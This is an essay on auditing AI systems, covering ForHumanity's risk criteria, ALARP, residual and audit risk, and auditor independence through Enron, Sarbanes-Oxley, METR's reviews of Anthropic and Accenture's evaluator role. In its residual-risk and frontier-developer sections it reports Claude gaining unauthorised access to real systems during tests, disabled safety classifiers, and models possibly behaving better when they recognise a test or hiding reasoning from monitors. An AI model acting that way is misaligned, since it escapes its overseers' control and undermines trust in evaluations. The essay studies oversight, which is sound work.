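chance of a penalty × size of the penalty > profit from the harm + cost of preventing it

Harm to patients counts in this inequality only to the extent that courts, regulators or customers turn it into a penalty.

Carrier's own example has the same gap. In the Pondering AI interview, he discusses the $1.4 billion Meta had to pay under Texas's biometric data law and the $5 billion over Cambridge Analytica, sums he has heard people dismiss as the cost of doing business. He is certain that complying with the Texas law would have cost far less than $1.4 billion, perhaps closer to a hundredth of it. His estimate covers the controls but not any profit Meta would have lost by obeying the law. Carrier admits that he doesn't know how much Meta made and that it may have been far more than the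 fine.

He replies that directors and shareholders should refuse to profit from breaking the law, however much money is involved. This moral argument is stronger than the claim about exposure because it doesn't depend on the company getting caught. It is also a good reason for auditors to report harm to people as a separate item, even when the company's lawyers estimate its liability at zero.

### What happens to the benefits

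Counting only harm can lead auditors to condemn a system that does more good than harm. Suppose that for every 10,000 patients, the chatbot's wrong answers injure five, while its right answers prevent 40 injuries among people who would otherwise have guessed. An audit that records only the five injuries makes the chatbot look worse than no chatbot. Anyone who decided solely by minimising the downside would always favour switching the system off.

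Part of the problem is the choice of comparison. The 40 injuries are also harms, and they would happen if the hospital withdrew the chatbot. An auditor who compared injuries with and without the chatbot would find 35 fewer with it, without counting convenience or profit. But the auditor should still report the five injuries, because the people who suffer them may be quite different from the 40. Some benefits, such as an hour saved, are also not avoided injuries.

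ForHumanity can also reply that an audit informs someone else's decision. Carrier and Narayanan feed their results into the company's wider risk management, and Busted Cubicle's *Call to Action* quotes Carrier as saying "We don't recommend prohibitions". The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* similarly has senior leaders set how much risk the organisation will take. Those who decide can weigh the benefits against the harm. An auditor who combined the two into one number would make that choice for them and hide it.

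This reply works well for a report that a hospital reads before buying the chatbot, but less well for a mandatory certificate of the kind ForHumanity wants. If a company could not sell its product without the certificate, a failed audit would keep the product off the market, so whoever drafts the criteria would have to account for benefits in advance.

Carrier and colleagues seem to accept this. They put reducing risk to humans before companies' compliance costs, but they also describe "tensions and tradeoffs" with people's need to benefit from AI as users, employees and shareholders. That is sensible, though it means ForHumanity's criteria already contain some judgement about benefits. It would help if the drafters published it.

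It also matters who weighs the benefit against the harm. If the company decides, it collects the revenue while patients bear the harm. A hospital or regulator is better placed to decide, provided it can see the figures.

### As much as possible, or as much as is reasonable

Carrier wants the "maximum amount of risk mitigations possible". Taken literally, this has no stopping point short of withdrawing the product. British safety law has a different test, under which an employer must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Its usual source is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when an unsupported roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. As a formula,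 the employer may reject a safeguard only if:

cost of the safeguard > k × harm it would prevent

The factor k is greater than 1, which tilts the scales towards safety. The law doesn't fix its value, and graver risks call for a larger one. With an illustrative factor of 3 and invented figures, the chatbot's maker might reach these decisions:

| Safeguard | Yearly cost | Harm prevented per year | Ordinary cost-benefit test | ALARP | As much as possible |
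|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter that blocks dangerous doses | $50,000 | $600,000 | Adopt | Adopt | Adopt |
| Pharmacist reviews a larger sample of answers | $300,000 | $150,000 | Reject | Adopt | Adopt |
| Pharmacist approves every answer before the patient sees it | $5 million | $200,000 | Reject | Reject | Adopt |

Having a pharmacist approve every answer would cost $25 for each dollar of harm prevented. A company required to do this might well withdraw the chatbot, and patients would go back to guessing.

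Carrier and colleagues write of the risk left after "maximized risk mitigations", but ForHumanity's documents are less absolute. An almost identical sentence in *FH Risk Foundations* has "optimizing risk mitigations", and to optimise, a company has to weigh safeguards against something else. ForHumanity's *Risk Management Policy* also has the organisation set its own risk tolerance, which would serve little purpose if it had to do everything possible. ForHumanity's "should" criteria are even looser than ALARP, since a company can decline a recommended safeguard without showing that its cost is grossly disproportionate.

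ALARP is also easier to audit than a duty to do everything possible, which an auditor could never certify because the company could always add one more safeguard. Under ALARP, the company can list each safeguard it rejected, with what it would have cost and how much harm it would have prevented, and the auditor can check the figures.

This approach is weakest where it relies on the company's own estimates, because the company has a strong incentive to overstate costs and understate harm. The company may also have to put a price on an injury, which people will dispute. An auditor can at least check how wrong the estimates would have to be to change the decision. In the table, the company could still refuse to have a pharmacist approve every answer if the harm prevented were eight times the estimate. If doubling the estimated harm would reverse a refusal, the auditor should ask for better evidence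 before accepting the refusal.

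## Residual risk: what remains after safeguards

When the chatbot's maker declines to have a pharmacist approve every answer, the risk that the pharmacist would have removed stays with patients as part of the residual risk. Hardly anyone disputes Carrier's second premise, that some risk always remains. It is much harder to say how large that risk is and who is entitled to call it acceptable.

### Two filters and what gets past them

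Suppose that without safeguards the chatbot would give 1,000 dangerous answers per million. This is its inherent risk. The company installs one filter that stops 95% of dangerous answers and another that stops 80%. The chance that the safeguards fail to stop a problem is the control risk, and the dangerous answers that still reach patients are the residual risk:

residual risk = inherent risk × share the first filter misses × share of those that the second also misses

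Suppose a model produces 1,000 dangerous answers, which pass through two filters. Tested alone, the first misses 5% and the second misses 20%. If the filters fail independently, the first lets through 50 answers and the second lets through a fifth of those, leaving 10. If the second misses everything the first misses, all 50 remain and the second filter adds nothing. Testing the second filter alone can't distinguish these cases, so an auditor has to run it on the answers that got past the first. The filters are likely to miss some of the same answers if the company trained both on the same examples, since an unusual spelling of a drug's name could get past both.

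A single setting can also disable several safeguards at once. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are automatic filters, to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that these filters did not run on the company's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated some 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so no reviewer would see what the filters should have caught. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, but Anthropic concedes that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

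Anthropic later had a model scan everything the contractors had typed. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams, 378 came from deliberate red-teaming, and 62 came from neither. If the scan was reliable, few people exploited the gap.

The episode also affects how much weight to give a company's stated residual risk. In the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", based on the safeguards it believed it was running. It listed real-time classifiers among its protections, but the filters were still off for contractors when it published the report.

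### Why a clean audit does not mean low risk

Financial auditors have a formula for the chance that a serious problem exists and they give a clean opinion anyway:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a serious problem would arise without safeguards, control risk is the chance that the safeguards would not stop it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor would miss it. With values of 50%, 40% and 25%, audit risk is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 5%.

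An auditor who wants to bring this down to 2% has to reduce detection risk to 10%, perhaps by testing more conversations or sending more experienced staff. The auditor can assess the other two factors but cannot control them, because they depend on the product and how the company runs it. There is a 20% chance that a serious problem exists when the auditor arrives, and any such problem will remain after the audit unless the company fixes it.

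A hospital reading a clean audit report needs to know how likely a problem still is when the auditor has found none. That probability depends heavily on the company, as two invented cases show. Both assume that the auditor never raises a false alarm.

| | Safer company | Riskier company |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent risk | 50% | 90% |
| Control risk | 40% | 80% |
| Chance that a serious problem exists | 20% | 72% |
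| Detection risk | 25% | 25% |
| Audit risk | 5% | 18% |
| Chance of a serious problem after a clean report | 6% | 39% |

The auditor is equally good in both cases, and the two clean reports could be identical. For the riskier company, 18% of audits miss a real problem and 28% correctly find none, so about 39% of clean reports (18 of 46) are wrong.

Even an auditor who never missed anything could certify a system with considerable residual risk. If the criterion requires filters that stop 95% of dangerous answers, a chatbot that produces 1,000 dangerous answers per million passes even though 50 per million still reach users. A clean audit is evidence that the company met the criteria, but it is evidence of low residual risk only if the criteria limit the harm that remains.

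Auditors seldom know their detection risk, and searches that look thorough can fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes one such failure in the company's search of its own records. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with the evaluator METR, Anthropic staff found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. An outside auditor who relied on the first scan would have missed it too. The discovery also lends some support to Carrier's view that companies check their work better when someone else will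 look at it.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is better evidence, but a method that missed half of all such incidents would still have about a 6% chance of finding all four (0.5⁴). Anthropic also knew what those four looked like, and a Claude model reviewing another Claude model's work may miss the same problems.

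### Can residual risk be a sum?

ForHumanity's *NIST AI RMF Draft #2 Feedback* (2022) defines residual risk as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". Read literally, this excludes dangerous answers that get past a chatbot's filters, because the company has mitigated that risk. ForHumanity presumably means the part of each risk that remains after safeguards. Even then, the remaining risks can be added together only in some cases.

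Expected harms can be added together. If the company expects two injuries a year from wrong doses and three from missed drug interactions, it should expect five in total, even if they tend to happen together, as long as it counts no injury twice. But adding the probabilities that two safeguards will fail doesn't show how likely they are to fail together. Suppose the filter and the pharmacist's monthly review each have a 10% chance of failing in a given year. The sum is 20% whether or not the failures are linked. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail in 1% of years. If they always fail together because of a shared cause, such as a cut in staff, both fail in 10% of years.

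Unknown risks are a bigger difficulty, since nobody can count a risk that nobody has noticed. Carrier and Narayanan address part of this problem with the term "risk indicator", which means a sign of harm whose cause is unclear, such as a cluster of complaints from kidney patients that the company can't explain. If the company never finds the cause, the indicator still counts as residual risk. This is a good rule, because otherwise a company could lower its reported residual risk by not investigating. They also suggest tracking how much harm comes from incidents that the risk assessment had not covered. If the assessment missed three of the chatbot's last ten incidents, an auditor should assume that it still omits many risks.

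Risks also don't all have a common unit. ForHumanity's *FH Risk Management Framework* considers risks to the company, people, society and the environment, and concludes that all of them "result in a residual risk". There is no agreed way to add the harm from a lawsuit to the harm from an overdose or a leaked prescription. The company could put a price on each, but its choice of prices would largely determine the total. Including the company's own losses would also undo the separation between corporate and human risk that ForHumanity argues for elsewhere.

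A list of the remaining risks would be more useful than a single total. For each hazard, the company could record how severe the remaining harm is, how often it expects that harm to occur, who would suffer it and which other hazards share its causes. An auditor can check each entry, though someone still has to decide whether the risks are tolerable as a whole.

### Who may accept the remainder

Carrier and Narayanan list five ways to treat a risk: avoiding, reducing, sharing, transferring and accepting it. The word "treatment" fits acceptance poorly, because a company that accepts a risk changes nothing for the patient, who still bears it.

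ForHumanity's answer is to tell users about the remaining risks, as a medicine's leaflet lists its side effects. But the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to judge that a new drug's benefits outweigh its risks before a company can sell it, and a doctor often decides whether it suits the patient. A chatbot user may get only the warning, with no such screening beforehand. People who are affected by a system but don't use it cannot consent to its risks through a warning to users.

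Three well-known frameworks also leave much of the decision to the company:

| | ISO 14971, for medical devices | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | EU AI Act, Article 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who first judges the remaining risk | The manufacturer, under a policy set by top management | The organisation, under its own risk tolerance | The provider of the high-risk system |
| What the framework asks for | Acceptable risk for each hazard and overall; if more safeguards are impracticable, benefits that outweigh the risk | A record of the remaining negative risks | Acceptable risk for each hazard and overall |
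| Who learns about it | Users, who receive information on significant residual risks | Whoever can see the record | Deployers, through the instructions for use |
| Legal force | A voluntary standard that regulators widely recognise | Voluntary | Binding once it applies |

ISO 14971 has the most developed test for residual risk. Before accepting a high risk, a manufacturer has to look for further safeguards and, if none is practicable, show from data and literature that the medical benefit outweighs the risk. It also has to judge the risk of the device as a whole, since many small risks can add up to an unacceptable one.

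ForHumanity seems to have influenced NIST, though it did not get what it most wanted. In September 2022 it complained that NIST's draft framework had no process for unmitigated risk, and called mandatory disclosure to users "the most critical adjustment" NIST could make. NIST published the final version in January 2023. Its item MANAGE 1.4 covers residual risks to both buyers and end users of AI systems, and defines them in ForHumanity's words. But NIST asks organisations only to document these risks. According to EPIC, a US privacy group, NIST's suggested actions include noting which risks the organisation has accepted, transferred or barely mitigated. This record helps an auditor find out who accepted which risks, but it helps patients less because they may never see it. NIST warns that people may assume AI systems work well in all settings, and an internal record won't correct that assumption.

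The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act went further. Its Article 9, which ForHumanity quoted to NIST as a model, stated that residual risks "shall be communicated to the user", but the final Act of 2024 omits that sentence. The omission matters less to patients than it might appear, because "user" in the proposal meant an organisation or professional using the system, which the final Act calls a "deployer". For the chatbot, that would be the hospital. Article 13 of the final Act still requires the provider to tell deployers about known or foreseeable circumstances in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, so the hospital should learn much of what the deleted sentence would have told it. Neither version of Article 9 gives patients a right to be told about the residual risk.

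The final text also narrows Article 9 to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Providers do not have to answer for things they cannot influence, but the article leaves out risks that nobody can reduce, which are the clearest cases of residual risk.

These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI postpones them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

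### Design first, warnings last

ISO 14971 and Article 9 both set an order for safeguards. The company should first remove or reduce a hazard through design, then add protective measures for whatever it cannot design out, and finally provide information and training.

The chatbot's maker could design out many dosage errors by having the chatbot show the approved leaflet instead of composing its own answer about doses. A filter that blocks dangerous doses would be a protective measure, and a notice telling patients to check every dose with a pharmacist would be information. The leaflet protects even patients who never think about safety, as does the filter when it works, but the notice protects only those who read it and act on it.

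Specialists in medical devices have argued over whether giving users safety information reduces risk. ISO 14971 treats it as a way to control risk, but an annex to the 2012 European edition contradicted this. EU law at the time required manufacturers to inform users about residual risks. According to the annex, a risk must already be residual before users can be informed about it, so manufacturers should not count the information as reducing the risk further.

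The annex was too strict about instructions but right about disclosures. An instruction such as "Check every dose with a pharmacist" gives patients a way to avoid the harm. If 50 dangerous answers per million get through and a fifth of the patients who receive them check and are corrected, 40 patients remain exposed. A disclosure such as "About 50 answers in a million contain a dangerous dose" doesn't help patients spot the dangerous answers. Some may decide not to use the chatbot, which lowers the number of people exposed, but the risk per answer stays the same.

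The annex also guarded against companies replacing safeguards with warnings, which cost almost nothing. A company could assume that its notice would prevent 80% of injuries, remove the second filter, and claim that patients were no worse off, but the 80% would be a guess about how patients behave. An auditor can prevent this by asking for separate figures for the residual risk before and after warnings, and by accepting the second only if the company has tested the warning on people like its users.

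ForHumanity's own process is consistent with the strict view. Carrier and Narayanan do not include disclosure among their five risk treatments, and they require it for the risk that remains after treatment. Disclosure is meant to let people choose, so a company cannot use it as a reason to do less about the risk.

### How frontier developers state what remains

Frontier AI companies cannot count catastrophes as the chatbot's maker counts wrong doses, so they mostly describe residual risk in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) describes the risk that the company's models would act on their own and contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with one review by its own staff and another by METR. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk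 Report* (2025), METR saw both redacted and unredacted drafts.

The February 2026 edition of the *Risk Report* covered the whole company, including models it used only internally, and rated four threats:

| Threat | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by an AI model inside an organisation that relies on it | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research that speeds up technology dangerously | Very low |
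| Help with known types of chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Help with novel chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic assessed each threat in two ways. Marginal risk is what its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. Absolute risk is what the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. A company's marginal risk can look small simply because its competitors are dangerous. For example, if every chatbot on the market gave wrong drug doses, one more would add little marginal risk even though patients would still be at risk.

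Anthropic concluded that its work so far passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because staying in business let it do potentially beneficial things. It may be right, but it accepted the risk on the public's behalf.

METR agreed with the low ratings but repeatedly found the arguments for them too weak. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a separate Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, after seeing an unredacted version and other material. It accepted the rating of "very low but not negligible". It mainly disagreed about how well Anthropic's tests would reveal bad behaviour, since a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more. The fourth security incident that Anthropic found in August dates from January and involved an early version of the same model. It was a different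 sort of failure, but it shows that Anthropic had undiscovered relevant evidence in its records when it published the rating.

METR (2026) was harsher in its May review of the February section on automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey of what the model could do. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. It also thought the argument overlooked the danger from AI that greatly speeds up research without fully automating it. On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the rating. It agreed that the risk was very low only after considering other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. In an updated version that took account of Anthropic's planned corrections, *Review of "Risks from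 automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR still found the conclusion inadequately supported.

In both reviews, METR's confidence came partly from the model's record after release. In March it wrote that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Outsiders have no such record for an unreleased model. By August, Anthropic had an unreleased model, called Model 2, that it did not plan to sell.

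In the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company set out its case on misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what its developers intend, as a chain of numbered claims. The central calculation resembles the one for the chatbot's filters. For each type of misalignment, it multiplies three factors:

expected harm = chance that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of that harm the safeguards do not prevent

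Anthropic then adds up the types, including misalignment it does not know about. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Mowshowitz calls this an accounting identity, true by definition but of doubtful use if nobody can measure the terms. That criticism of the sum is fair, but the breakdown lets readers see which claim they doubt.

The most important claim is the first, that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, such as reasoning or acting without leaving signs that monitors could detect. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic admits many of the other claims would fail if this one were false. Because so many of the claims depend on the first, together they give less reassurance than their number suggests. He also doubts that Anthropic would notice a misbehaving model, since the company overlooked Claude's unintended internet access until problems at OpenAI prompted it to search.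 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", and Mowshowitz says the reason was greater uncertainty.

METR reviewed this part of the August edition using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call the review relatively lightweight in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing from the review. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

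Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The following month, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report's August edition and extensive unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, so Anthropic could be right about the current risk and still be late in preparing for the next model's.

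Readers cannot check most of the evidence behind that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of important evidence it could not discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions a more serious problem, because another expert might have read the same evidence differently.

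METR has also tried assessing companies directly. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered the risk from AI agents working inside these companies. METR wrote the risk assessment itself, so the companies did not get to choose which argument outsiders would examine.

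## What it means for an auditor to be independent

Even when METR writes the risk assessment, the company decides whether to give METR access and can refuse next time. Carrier's third premise was that people cut corners under pressure from a deadline or a boss. If outsiders face the same pressure, that premise is no reason to bring them in, and an auditor who needs the company's goodwill is not entirely free of it.

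### In fact and in appearance

Accountants distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. Auditors are independent in fact if no interest or relationship biases their judgement, and independent in appearance if a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would have no reason to suspect such bias.

Suppose the auditor of the medicines chatbot is married to the head of sales at the company that makes it. If she weighs the evidence fairly, she is independent in fact. But patients can't tell whether she does, so accountants' rules would keep her off the job either way. Such rules can disqualify an auditor for a marriage, a shareholding or a consulting contract, but they can't do much about one who privately hopes the company will hire him next year.

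Whether an auditor appears independent also depends on the observer. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics in the United States have attacked some outside evaluators for their ties to effective altruism. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them treat AI catastrophe as a priority, so these critics presumably suspect that such evaluators will exaggerate the danger. Other critics think evaluators are too friendly with the companies. No auditor could satisfy everyone, which is why the accountants' test refers to a reasonable and informed observer.

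Independence is also easy to confuse with competence, access and honesty. A retired pharmacist with no ties to the chatbot's maker is independent, but may not be competent to test software. An independent expert who sees only the public version lacks access. Even one with full access could still invent a site visit, because independence removes only some motives for lying. An auditor can also be honest without being independent. For example, one who likes the client may sincerely give it the benefit of every doubt.

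AI companies and evaluators both treat independence as a distinct requirement. Anthropic lists independence separately from expertise, and says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluators, covers independence, access and transparency, according to a progress report by METR (2025), whose staff contributed to the standard. Evaluators have therefore helped write the rules on their own independence, and lawmakers are only beginning to write rules on the subject.

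### Five threats

The international ethics code for accountants sorts the threats to independence into five kinds. All of them can arise in AI auditing:

- Self-interest: the auditor gains or loses by the verdict. An engineer who owns shares in an AI company would lose money if her own audit found its models too dangerous to sell.
- Self-review: the auditor judges work that he or his firm helped to produce. METR has supported AI companies in developing their safety policies. If it helped a company set a danger threshold and later assessed whether that threshold was sensible, it would be reviewing its own advice.
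- Familiarity: the auditor is too close to the people under examination. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them.
- Advocacy: the auditor promotes the client's cause. A consultant who has spent a year recommending the chatbot to hospitals would find it awkward to report that it gives dangerous doses.
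- Intimidation: the client, or someone else, can punish the auditor. An AI company could threaten to sue, or simply stop giving an evaluator access to its models.

A threat to independence is a reason to look for a safeguard, but it does not prove that anyone's judgement has been compromised. METR, for example, says in *About METR* that it mitigates conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports on companies. That disclosure allowed Gyges to make the criticism.

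Gyges argues that METR would probably have to stop assessing Anthropic if it followed the rules for accountants, who would normally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they audit. This is a fair objection to how independent METR appears, but it is weak evidence about METR's judgement, because METR has often rejected Anthropic's reasoning in print. Gyges also complains that METR has too few staff for the job, but this concerns capacity and would apply equally to an evaluator with no personal ties to the company it assesses.

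### What happened at Enron

Carrier's usual example of lost independence is Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms. He said on Pondering AI that Andersen's advisers showed Enron how to move risks and costs off its balance sheet, then "walked around the corner" and told their audit colleagues how to treat them. His account is broadly right, but the details matter for anyone writing rules.

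Enron, an energy trader in Houston, used partnerships, some run by its own finance chief, to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. In 2000 it paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. An investigation by Enron's board later found that Andersen had charged $5.7 million for advice on two groups of these partnerships. Much of this advice came from Andersen's audit side, so a firm without a consulting department can still end up reviewing its own work.

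The other threats were present too. Enron's chief accounting officer had once been an Andersen auditor. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's own accounting specialists, objected to Enron's methods, Enron complained, and in March 2001 Andersen took him off Enron matters. A month earlier, Andersen partners had met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. They decided to keep it, knowing that its accounting was aggressive and noting that its fees might reach $100 million a year.

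In November 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated several years of profits, and in December it filed for bankruptcy. Staff at Andersen, its auditor, had meanwhile shredded many Enron documents. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002, and the firm stopped auditing public companies that summer. The charge concerned the documents, not the quality of the audits. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had given the jury incorrect instructions, but by then almost nothing of the firm was left.

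### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which applies to the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its main changes answer the threats fairly directly:

- An audit firm may not sell an audit client certain services, including bookkeeping, valuations, the design of financial computer systems and outsourced internal audit.
- A committee of independent directors, not the managers, hires, pays and oversees the auditor.
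- The lead audit partner must hand over after five years. A firm may not audit a company if one of its top executives worked on that audit for the firm within the previous year.
- Company officers may not coerce, manipulate or mislead the auditor.
- A new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects audit firms and can punish them.

The company still pays its auditor, but different people inside the company now choose the auditor, and a different body oversees its work. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage would like an AI equivalent of the PCAOB, the US body that oversees the auditors of public companies, with the power to pay better than the government does, impose fines and withdraw accreditation.

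ForHumanity based its own rules on the Act, but its audit manual describes the Act inaccurately. The manual gives the Act's date as 2001 and states that an auditor may receive nothing from the auditee except reasonable audit fees. The Act allows some other fees. For example, an audit firm may sell a client tax advice if the committee of directors approves beforehand.

### ForHumanity's rules

ForHumanity's rule is stricter than the law it cites. Under the manual, an audit firm may earn only audit fees from an auditee and may not offer it any other service. The firm may not advise and audit the same client within 12 months, a restriction that also covers its employees, contractors and subcontractors. It may still advise some clients and audit others.

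A rule against collusion also bars audit firms and pre-audit advisers from referring clients to each other regularly and "excessively", because each would get used to the other's habits and stop checking carefully. An adviser who knows that an auditor never asks for incident logs might well stop preparing them. The clause doesn't specify how many referrals are excessive, so a firm could dispute almost any number.

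The auditor is liable for falsely asserting that a company complies, but the pre-audit adviser is not. ForHumanity can also inspect whichever audit reports and supporting working papers it chooses.

The rules would let a firm that designed the chatbot maker's complaints procedure in January 2026 audit it in February 2027, even if the company had not changed a word of it. Twelve months may weaken a commercial relationship, but the firm would still be auditing its own work. It would be better to bar a firm from auditing anything it designed for as long as the client uses it. The manual also undercuts its ban on other services by letting the audit firm help an auditee with "compliance guidance" on changes that would require a new certificate. The firm can harmlessly tell a client that the rules have changed, but if it explains how to meet the new ones, it is doing the job of a pre-audit adviser.

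### Who pays, and what pulls the other way

The general worry about paid auditors can be set out as a short argument:

1. Auditors respond to incentives, as other people do.
2. The auditee chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to come back.
3. The auditee usually prefers a favourable finding.
4. So findings will drift towards what the auditee wants, unless something counters the drift.

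This argument applies even if nobody is corrupt. Audits involve many judgement calls, and an auditor who resolves each close one in the client's favour may never notice the pattern. The argument gives only the direction of the bias, and measuring its size takes experiments.

The usual reply accepts all this and points to the word "unless". An auditor sells credibility, so a firm that passes bad companies will lose its reputation and may have to pay damages. Carrier relies on this reply. He has no objection to the company paying, provided that the auditor is "at-risk". An auditor who cared only about money would then pass a doubtful company if:

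profit from keeping the client > chance of exposure × cost of exposure

Suppose the chatbot's auditor makes $100,000 a year from the client and expects to keep the client for five more years, so $500,000 is at stake. If a lenient verdict were exposed, it would cost the auditor $4 million in damages and lost business. At a 10% chance of exposure, the expected cost is $400,000, so leniency is profitable. It stops being profitable when the chance reaches 12.5%.

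Liability deters bad audits only where they come to light, and in AI they often may not. The evidence is confidential, and a patient who takes a wrong dose may never trace the error to a chatbot, let alone to its auditor. A firm with $10 million in assets and insurance can also lose no more from a billion-dollar disaster than from a $10 million one, so liability is weakest for the catastrophes that frontier auditors worry about most. Injured outsiders may be unable to sue at all. In *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990), Britain's House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no duty of care to investors who had relied on the audited accounts when buying shares. ForHumanity says its auditors act on behalf of the public, but a court would have to agree that this gives the public a claim.

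Another problem with reputation is that the companies being audited choose the auditor. A reputation for strictness may impress hospitals but deter the chatbot makers who would pay for the audit.

Arthur Andersen's reputation and broad client base did not keep it independent of Enron. Enron's $52 million in fees was less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole had good reason to protect its name. But Enron was an enormous client for the Houston partners, who made the decisions. An AI audit firm should know how much each lead auditor's pay, as well as its own revenue, depends on a single client.

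### An evaluator that is also a large customer

Nearly all auditors, in every field, take a fee from the auditee, so a fee alone shouldn't disqualify an auditor as independent. It makes more sense to ask what other ties the auditor has to the auditee.

Anthropic announced in September, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), that the consulting firm Accenture would test its models and safeguards from inside Anthropic. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is funding the evaluation directly and conceded in the announcement that pooled or government money would be better, though neither is available yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

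ForHumanity's rule on fees does not clearly cover this last tie, because it restricts what an auditor sells to the auditee, and here the auditor is buying. The ISO/IEC vocabulary would cover it, since a third party must have no user interest in the product. By that definition, Accenture looks more like a second party. As a customer, Accenture has its own reasons to want Claude to be safe. But a firm that has built part of its business on a tool would also suffer if its evaluators found the tool unfit to use.

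Anthropic seems to recognise the problem. According to The Decoder, its policy framework would require the largest developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, a requirement Accenture would have trouble meeting. The framework also proposes rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, to prevent "evaluator shopping" for the most lenient one. Assignment is the more important idea because an auditor has much less reason to please a company that didn't choose it, though the company could still pay the auditor's fee.

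### Evaluators with a desk at the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier AI company give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access (Amodei, 2026). The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this at once and cited banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. The evaluators could publish what they found. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

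Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes two sceptics of the plan. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, called Amodei's view of the task "extremely naive". He expects evaluators who are given a badge and a desk to start going to Friday staff drinks and end up having to criticise their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both also distrust the redactions. Chiodo thinks a company whose first proposal reserves the right to hold things back has already failed on safety. Edwards expects political and commercial considerations to determine what gets redacted.

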